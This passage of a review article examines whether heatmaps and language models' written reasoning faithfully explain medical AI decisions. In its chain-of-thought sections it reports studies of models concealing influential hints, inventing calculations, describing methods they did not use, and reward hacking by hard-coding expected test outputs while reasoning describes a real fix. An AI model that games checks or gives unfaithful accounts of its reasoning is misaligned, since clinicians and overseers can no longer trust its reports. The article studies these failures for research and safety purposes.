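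If treatment then brings the patient's lactate back to normal, the risk drops to 0.2 in model A but stays at 0.8 in model B. A clinician who had read "lactate: +0.3" could not have known which to expect. The calculation is correct and fairly divides the 0.6 difference between this patient's risk and the baseline, but the clinician wanted to know what would happen if lactate changed.

### The impossibility theorems

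Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues showed how general this problem is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their main theorem covers scoring methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output over the baseline. And if a model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the patient. (Bilodeau and colleagues call the first property completeness, but it concerns arithmetic and does not mean that an explanation leaves out no factor.)

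The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the patient's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models the scores do give the right answer. The lactate example illustrates the theorem but is not an instance of it, because its features are all yes-or-no.

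Suppose a user has only the scores to judge whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Any rule for deciding has a sensitivity and a specificity, the rates at which it gets each of the two possibilities right. By the theorem, these rates add up to at most 1 in the worst case over the models in the family, which is no better than tossing a coin.

A model with a single feature shows why. Its one score must equal the output for the patient minus the average baseline output. If the predicted risk is 0.6 at the patient's lactate level and averages 0.2 at baseline, lactate scores +0.4 whether the risk curve is rising or falling at that level.

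A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and checked the scores against what the networks did when a feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the datasets was clinical, and each image "feature" was a single pixel, which is a harsher test than asking about a region. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) addresses a related problem, proving that individual feature scores fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and that scoring features in groups can help.

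Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. In the lactate example, one extra run with normal lactate is enough to distinguish model A from model B. Images need far more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 would detect over 90% of networks that respond to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

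### Scrambling the network

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

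Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, and its heatmaps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken a heatmap from a scrambled network for a real explanation.

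The test is now standard, but passing it is not enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task at hand. Newer methods can still fail it. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one variant's heatmaps remained almost identical after the network's last three layers were randomized. The result can also depend on how one measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study on medical images, one kind of heatmap had a similarity of 0.963 to the original after scrambling (1 means identical), but the most important tenth of patches in the two heatmaps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give.

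### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Passing the scrambling test shows only that a heatmap depends on the network in some way. A harder test is whether the heatmap marks the place where a radiologist sees the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, preprint July 2022, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings in chest radiographs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how closely experts match one another.

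Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists. It was also 29.4% worse on a more lenient measure, which checked only whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline. It did worst on lung lesions, which are often small. The network recognised medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers almost perfectly (AUC 0.969), yet the hottest point lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. But for consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the second group of radiologists did.

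Consolidation is the finding closest to the shadow in the emergency department. Saporta and colleagues excluded pneumonia itself because it is a clinical diagnosis that nobody can make from the film alone. So there is no agreed outline for checking a pneumonia heatmap.

Heatmaps from better networks still fall short of radiologists. On the same benchmark, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues found in *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) that Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the outline in 37.6% of cases, against 81.4% for the radiologists in the earlier study. They used a single network, while Saporta and colleagues had combined 30, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models do not reliably help either.

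A heatmap that misses the disease may still accurately show what the network used. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures entirely from a letter on the film, because every fracture in its training data was marked "R" and every healthy bone "L". One explanation method correctly highlights the letter. Another highlights bones at random and sometimes hits a fracture. A comparison with radiologists' outlines would rank the second method higher. Saporta and colleagues had already acknowledged that when a heatmap highlights the wrong place, it is hard to know whether the method or the network is at fault.

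### Comparing heatmaps with what the network used

To avoid this problem, researchers need to know what the network used. To make this possible, Jin and colleagues generated artificial brain scans with two types of tumour, one round and one irregular. As in real MRI, each case had four kinds of scan. The tumour's shape always matched the correct label on one kind, matched it 70% of the time on another, and gave no information about it on the remaining two. The researchers confirmed that the trained network relied only on the first kind, where it was 99% accurate. A faithful heatmap would therefore have highlighted only the tumour in that scan.

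None of the 16 methods they tested came close. The best was Guided Backpropagation, the method that had been unaffected by scrambled weights. It put 49% of its heat there on average, and Grad-CAM put 2%. Guided Backpropagation tends to trace outlines, and the tumour's outline happened to be what mattered in these scans, so it may have scored well without reflecting how the network worked at all.

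Jin and colleagues checked on real scans whether heatmaps matched the tumour better when the AI's answer was correct. For many methods there was a statistical difference, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly use them to spot an error. Six neurosurgeons who rated the heatmaps barely agreed with one another (0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

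When nobody knows in advance what a network uses, researchers fall back on perturbation tests. The deletion test erases pixels step by step and records how fast the output falls. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels back in order of importance. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues used both in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). They trained a brain tumour classifier in a way that made its Grad-CAM heatmaps more consistent, and the hottest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the result of a third test did not change. The heatmaps matched the tumour more often without clearly becoming more faithful to what the network used. The study had one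 dataset and one training run per split, so the small differences may be noise.

An image with grey squares on it is unlike the network's training images, so in these tests the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the covered area mattered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that filling the removed areas with a fixed value can distort the results. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, one test of this general kind on chest radiographs gave Grad-CAM a score of 0.594 and a random mask 0.683. Another test favoured methods like Grad-CAM, so the two tests cannot both be good measures of the same thing.

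For newer systems that write text, the heatmap often shows "attention", the weight the model gives each part of the image as it writes. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested such heatmaps in *Attention Without Grounding* (2026). They divided each chest radiograph into up to 256 patches, covered each patch in turn, and measured how much the model's answer shifted. They then compared these measurements with the attention heatmap. If the heatmap were faithful, the two would have a clear positive correlation. The correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, and −0.12 for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. On a second dataset, the MedGemma correlations were about +0.06, still close to zero. Only LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation on the first dataset (0.14), but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, so there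 was little influence for the heatmap to match.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed their checks with Grad-CAM, and conclude that the fault lies in the language models' heatmaps. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it sounds. The classifiers passed because their heatmaps scored better than shuffled ones. One of them, a DenseNet, had 20.9% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best language model. In the insertion test, the DenseNet's heatmap scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. Such a small margin over chance is far from enough to show a clinician what drove the answer on one film.

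### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, so a reader often lacks the agreement that might justify more trust. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared popular methods on the same predictions and found that they frequently differed over which features mattered most, in what order and even in which direction. The data scientists interviewed for the study had met such conflicts in their own work and had no principled way to settle them. Many used a favourite method or chose whichever explanation matched their intuition, and the second approach amounts to choosing an explanation because it seems plausible.

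The same thing happens with medical images. *qZACH-ViT* applied several explanation methods to one prediction for the same retinal scan. Some highlighted a narrow band near the bottom and others a broad, diffuse area. A clinician shown only one of these heatmaps would not know how much of it depended on the developer's choice of method. Each method may measure something slightly different, as the gradient and the Shapley score do, but the clinician could not tell from the heatmap alone what was measured.

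Someone can also deliberately make these explanations misleading, for instance by changing an image in ways too small to see.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An explanation would be most valuable if it revealed a shortcut before the shortcut harmed anyone. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts to test whether explanations could reveal them. In one task, networks estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand radiographs. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training radiographs of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it to other radiographs made the network classify them as "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

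The researchers applied four heatmap methods to films with the tag, and the maps highlighted it both for the network that relied on it and for a normal network that ignored it. They compared each heatmap with a map of the tag alone, on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. The first network's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, and the normal network's scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A developer who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted would therefore find it hard to tell which network they had.

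A person who does not suspect the tag may look only at films without one, where the heatmap has no tag to highlight. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps on such films had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 to those of the normal network, so the shortcut left some trace. But a user would need a normal copy of the network to notice the difference, and even then would not learn that a tag had caused it. The heatmaps failed to reveal a third kind of shortcut, a slight blur of the background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

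Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who saw only the predictions of a classifier that relied on a shortcut gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5. With an explanation, the median fell to 3, a more cautious rating but not a rejection. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, only one type of explanation lowered the rating to 2. This type measures how much the network depends on a named concept, such as "tag", so someone has to think of the concept first.

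*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It evaluates methods by how well their explanations separate networks with a shortcut from networks without one. This is a reasonable measure of whether the explanations contain the information, but it does not show that a person would find it without a second network for comparison.

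### Where, but not why

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against relying on such explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021). Much of it would hold even if heatmaps were perfectly faithful. A heatmap shows *where* in the image the network found something important, but not *what* it found. The hot region over the right lower lung contains the shadow, but also ribs, blood vessels, the edge of the diaphragm and the grain of the image. The network may have responded to any of these, or to a texture that has no name in medicine. The clinician has to guess which, and will naturally assume that the network responded to what a radiologist would have seen.

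A heatmap is therefore least informative when it highlights the right area. If the heat falls on the corner marker, the clinician can discount the answer. Heat on the shadow shows only that the network made no obvious mistake, but it is likely to reassure the clinician more than that justifies. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot justify trust in individual decisions and that thorough validation is a better basis for trust.

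They do accept that explanations can help people who build and audit these systems, and explanations have a better record in that use. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to identify the side markers in their COVID-19 films. In *MedicalPatchNet*, four methods highlighted a chest tube on a film that the network had wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung. Doctors insert such tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the network had learned to recognise the treatment.

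Developers are in a much better position than the clinician on a night shift because they can look at heatmaps for thousands of films. If the heatmaps keep highlighting the same corner, developers have a lead that one noisy heatmap could not provide. They can follow it up with a perturbation test, as DeGrave and colleagues did. This test is essential because Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a tag that has no effect on the network's output, and such a false alarm could recur on film after film.

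Some faults will escape even this kind of search. Wienholt and colleagues point out that a manufacturer's image processing changes the contrast and texture of the whole film, so the evidence a network uses to recognise the machine can appear in every part of the image. The heatmap then looks much the same all over, so no single spot looks suspicious.

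## Written reasoning: what a language model says about itself

A language model can write out reasons for its answer without the second program that a heatmap requires. These reasons can also be more specific than a heatmap, which can only mark the shadow in the man's lung. A sentence can state that the shadow looks like infection and give grounds for ruling out fluid. How much such a sentence reveals about the model's computation depends partly on whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

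### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

Suppose the clinician in the emergency department types the cough, the fever, the blood results and a description of the shadow into a language model. The model writes several paragraphs of reasoning and then the word "pneumonia". When it writes that word, its input includes both the case and its own reasoning, so a sentence such as "the fever makes heart failure less likely" can change the answer.

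Newer models often write such reasoning at length. Developers train these *reasoning models* with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Their output has two parts, a chain of thought and a shorter answer meant for the user.

If the clinician asks "Why pneumonia?" after the model has given its diagnosis, the explanation cannot have influenced that diagnosis. The model could take the diagnosis already in the conversation as given and list findings that usually support it, as it could for a diagnosis someone else had made.

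Even a chain of thought may have no effect on the answer that follows it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes to an answer. One runs from the prompt (everything the user typed) through the written reasoning, and the other runs directly from the prompt. The direct route stays open because the model still has the case as input when it computes the answer. With *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer, they set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

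- *Sufficiency:* *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. Someone who has read only the reasoning has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- *Completeness:* *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. To someone who has read the reasoning, the prompt gives almost no further information about which answer the model will produce.
- *Necessity:* changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning can be sufficient without being complete or necessary. Suppose the typed case includes the line "family doctor suspects pneumonia", and this line changes the model's answer, but the reasoning mentions only the lung shadow. The reasoning is sufficient because a reader could predict the answer from it, but it is incomplete because it omits the doctor's suspicion. If the model would have answered "pneumonia" whatever the reasoning contained, the reasoning was not necessary either.

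A model's written reasoning can differ from its actual computation in three ways. The model's internal state may determine the answer before the reasoning begins. The reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. Or it may describe how people usually solve such a problem, even though the model solved this one differently.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how early the answer is fixed in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers cut off the reasoning at many points and tried to determine the final answer in three ways. They trained a *probe*, a small program, to predict the answer from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. In forced answering, they made the model answer at once. They also had another language model read the reasoning so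 far and report whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could infer the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near 0 means the text and the internal state developed at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning was for show even on hard questions.

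The researchers also stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident. This removed up to 80% of the text on the recall questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. The models therefore didn't need most of what they wrote on the recall questions to answer them correctly.

Expressions of doubt were more informative. Models backtracked or reconsidered almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected large shifts in the predicted answer. But the expressions of doubt did not consistently coincide with the shifts, so a reader could not use them to find the step that changed the answer.

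An answer reached before the reasoning is written may still be well grounded. Radiologists recognise many fractures at a glance and put the reasons into words afterwards. But reasons written after the answer give the clinician little evidence of what it was based on. An unwelcome influence can also affect the answer before the model starts writing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which models received planted hints. In predicting whether a model would use the hint, probes applied before any reasoning existed did as well as a language model that had read the entire chain of thought.

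### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers usually test whether reasoning leaves out a real influence by planting a hint in the prompt, so that they know what the influence was. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. In one version, the prompt included several worked multiple-choice questions in which the first option was always correct. Models then tended to choose the first option for the new question too. Their chains of thought gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the pattern, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

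Those models predated reasoning models. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Longer reasoning was no safeguard, because the chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

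Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that wrong answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another language model judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on it. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, at 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly better. The content of the hint mattered a great deal:

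| What the hint stated | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

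The professor's opinion is the closest to what happens in a hospital, where doctors often receive a case along with a colleague's suspicion about the diagnosis. When that opinion changed the model's answer, the written reasoning left out the opinion's influence nearly half the time.

The exact rates depend on the wording of the hints and on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's criteria were broader, and the model may have changed between the tests. A second scoring method, which first searched the same responses for keywords, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint. A response could pass that search just by mentioning the professor, even if its reasoning then gave other grounds for the answer. But under both scoring methods, every model sometimes left out an influential hint.

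Users may see even less than these figures suggest. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning behind them. In either case, a clinician who reads only the answer misses the hint.

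A hint can also be correct and go unacknowledged. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same held in medicine, a family doctor's correct suspicion could determine the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The clinician would then mistake the model's diagnosis for independent confirmation of that suspicion.

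Medical systems increasingly fetch information for themselves, for example by searching a patient's record, and this seems to make omissions in their written reasoning more common. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 recent models evidence of what a user would like to hear, such as the user's political leaning. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in a search result. Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so. All 15 models recorded it less often when the evidence came from a search, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling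 the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

These were questions of opinion, and the measure is strict, since reasoning that mentions a preference does not count unless it also records a decision to follow it. Still, a hospital record consists largely of raw notes, many of which include someone's view of the diagnosis.

Omissions also occur when prompts contain no planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used unmodified standard test questions. One sign of unfaithfulness was that a model gave the same answer to two questions that logically required different answers, and changed its argument each time to support that answer. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but still did it.

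Developers have found it hard to measure the problem in their own products. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and attributes the difficulty to the tests. The best models are now misled by planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases in which to check their reasoning. None of the hint experiments described here tested decisions about patients, and Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that examined whether the written reasoning caused the answer.

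### Adding 36 and 59

In the hint experiments, the model's written reasoning omits a factor. Written reasoning can also describe a method that the model did not use. The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which traces the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59.

The model used two paths at the same time to add the numbers. One estimated the sum, and the other determined its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 leave only 95 as the answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which it had not used: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

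The model's answer was right, and its explanation described a correct way to add, but the model had not added that way. Nobody could have discovered this by reading the explanation. Similarly, a medical model might classify a chest X-ray from its overall texture and then, when asked, describe the systematic search of heart, lungs and bones that radiology textbooks teach.

The same work found that Claude sometimes made up its working. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64, as its chain of thought stated. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If the prompt included a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

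These are a few short examples from one model, and Anthropic states that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, so a calculation could have taken place in the part the researchers could not see. The addition example is stronger evidence because the researchers found a working method, and it differed from the one the model described.

### Why training favours plausible accounts

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from how a language model learns. The model learns to explain addition by imitating the many explanations in the human-written text it is first trained on. It has no such guide for doing addition in its own network, and training keeps whatever method works, so the explanation need not match the method.

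*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that the training text includes people's accounts of their own thoughts, so a model can write convincingly about its "thinking" whether or not it has any access to its internal states.

Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this because the reward usually depends on the final answer, so a chain of thought that leads to a correct answer gets the same reward even if it omits something that influenced the answer. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that such training made reasoning only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. When they trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting hints, the models learned to do so but mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

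Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters cannot see the model's computation, so they can reward an explanation only for seeming right. This presumably pushes models towards plausible explanations and towards agreeing with the user. Young cites a study in which five leading assistants all tended to shift towards answers the user had suggested.

Training does not always make self-reports worse. Mayne and colleagues compared successive versions of one model, Olmo 3, and found signs that its explanations became more faithful in the later stages of training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to have certain preferences and then asked about them in a separate conversation. The models did come to report their preferences accurately, but much later in training than they acquired them. A model can therefore behave in a new way for some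 time before it can accurately describe that behavior.

### Asking again

A clinician who doubts the stated reasons may ask the same question again in a new conversation. Suppose the model answers "pneumonia" nine times out of ten and cites the shadow every time. An answer that kept changing would deserve less trust, but this consistency doesn't show that the shadow produced the answer. The same process produces all ten replies, so they can all share its faults. If the prompt includes the line "family doctor suspects pneumonia", the model can follow that line all ten times and never mention it.

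*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's similar criticism that many formal faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. The clinician would learn more by deleting the family doctor's line and asking again, since that at least changes the suspected cause.

Follow-up questions are also weak evidence because the model computes each reply from a conversation that already contains its diagnosis and earlier reasons, so the reply is likely to fit them. In an extreme case, Lindsey planted an out-of-place word, "bread", in a conversation as if Claude Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word in the next turn, the model described it as an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but first added the pattern that represents bread to the model's activations. This time the model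 accepted the word as intended, although it had not produced it.

The conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's reply to the follow-up must have depended partly on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text. Here that extra information led to a false account, and the person asking would have had no way of noticing.

### How well explanations predict behaviour

The strongest evidence in favour of self-reports comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave a model a short patient description and asked it, for example, whether the patient had heart disease and why. A second model then guessed what the first would answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two features, such as age. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If the first answer depended on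 age and the explanation included this, the guess made with the explanation should be more accurate.

The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which is a score of 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, three of them medical. Every model's explanations helped the predictor, with scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. The diabetes dataset had the highest average score, 42.8%, and a set of moral dilemmas had the lowest, 6.0%.

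These explanations are informative, but most of their value did not depend on the model's access to itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude 4.5 models, it fell from 30.2% to 28.0%. An outside model that knew the answer and could reason about the case thus provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference was small but consistent across all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

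The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. About 15% of explanations from the weakest model and about 7% from the leading ones were highly misleading. In the data on breast cancer recurrence, these explanations were 1.83 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. An average score is of limited use to a clinician reading a single explanation, who cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones. The cases were also short lists of features with yes-or-no answers, which are much simpler than a hospital record.

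### Tests of introspection

Researchers have also tested directly whether models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that nobody could get by watching their behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second could, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another test by Song and colleagues, in which models estimated the randomness in their own outputs no better than the randomness in other models' outputs.

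Lindsey used a more direct method called *concept injection*. The researcher records a model's activations for text with some feature, such as being all in capitals, and subtracts its activations for ordinary text. The difference represents the concept. The researcher then adds this difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Because the researcher injected the concept, they know the right answer, which is rare for claims about inner states.

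In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so immediately, before the injection had affected any text that the model could have inferred it from. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection had the right strength and location. They almost never reported an injection when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that other details in these reports, such as how the thought supposedly felt, may be invented.

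Light additional training can greatly raise the success rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts not used in training, without false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it locates the injection. This supports the view that the reports depend on the internal change.

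A model can also contain information about a change even if nobody has asked for it in the right way. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered a known part of the computation while models answered test questions. Using the activations, a simple probe detected whether an alteration had occurred with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, where guessing would give 50%. The probe's success shows that an accurate report is possible, but not that the model would write one.

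All these tasks are much easier than answering the clinician's question. A model needs far less self-knowledge to detect that something unusual has happened, or to name a single concept, than to list every factor that led to a diagnosis and how much each one counted.

### Training models to describe their own computation

If accurate self-reports do not arise on their own, developers might train models to give them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, to find out whether the hint changed the answer. They then trained a copy of the model to state whether the answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be.

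This training raised the share of Qwen's statements that were entirely correct from 8.9% to 83.4%. Before it, Qwen almost always wrote that the hint made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 58.1% after the same training on Qwen's behaviour, which suggests that Qwen's network contained useful information that Llama's lacked.

This is a large improvement on a narrow question. The training worked because the researchers could check whether the hint had affected the model's answer by removing it and running the model again. They can't run that test for a shortcut nobody suspects, so they have no correct answer to train on. A model trained to report hints might also learn to report other influences, but this experiment does not establish that. Li and colleagues recommend checking such self-descriptions by stricter methods when the stakes are high.

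Jia and colleagues changed how a model learns to reason. In one version, they blocked the training signal that would strengthen the direct route from prompt to answer, so the model had to improve mainly through its written reasoning. In one test, the model had to repair computer code. A model can cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, which passes the visible checks, while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug. After the modified training, cheating was easier to see in the reasoning. The models were small by current standards, and making a shortcut visible does not remove it, but being able to see it would already help a clinician a lot.

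### Reasoning that the model cannot do without

A chain of thought should be most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A network performs a limited number of steps for each fragment of text, so it has to write out the intermediate steps of a long calculation, where a reader can follow them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, for the point that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. The results of Boppana and colleagues fit this well, since the text and the internal state developed together on questions that required several steps. Smaller models, which could recall less, also needed more of their reasoning before the answer was fixed.

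Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may be incomplete. A model might need written steps to calculate a dose but also be swayed by a colleague's note that doesn't appear in them. Levy and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, suggest treating a chain of thought as a store for intermediate results rather than an attempt to communicate. Such a store could contain what the model needs for its next step but omit what a clinician would want to know.

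In medicine, written reasoning is probably more trustworthy for tasks such as adjusting an antibiotic dose for weight and kidney function, or reconciling a week of changing blood results. The clinician can check each step, and the model is likely to have used those steps to reach its answer. Recognising a familiar illness is more like the recall questions, where the answer came before the reasoning. A cough, a fever and a shadow in the lung are such a common combination that a model can probably diagnose pneumonia from them without writing any reasoning.

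## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the decision

Perturbation tests can check written reasons as well as heatmaps. If a model answers "pneumonia" for the man in the emergency department because of his fever, deleting the fever from the case or replacing it with a normal temperature should make that answer less likely. If nothing changes, the fever may have had no effect, even if the reasoning mentions it prominently.

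Deletion can expose reasons that a model cites but did not use, while planted hints can expose influences that it leaves out.

### Deleting what the model cited

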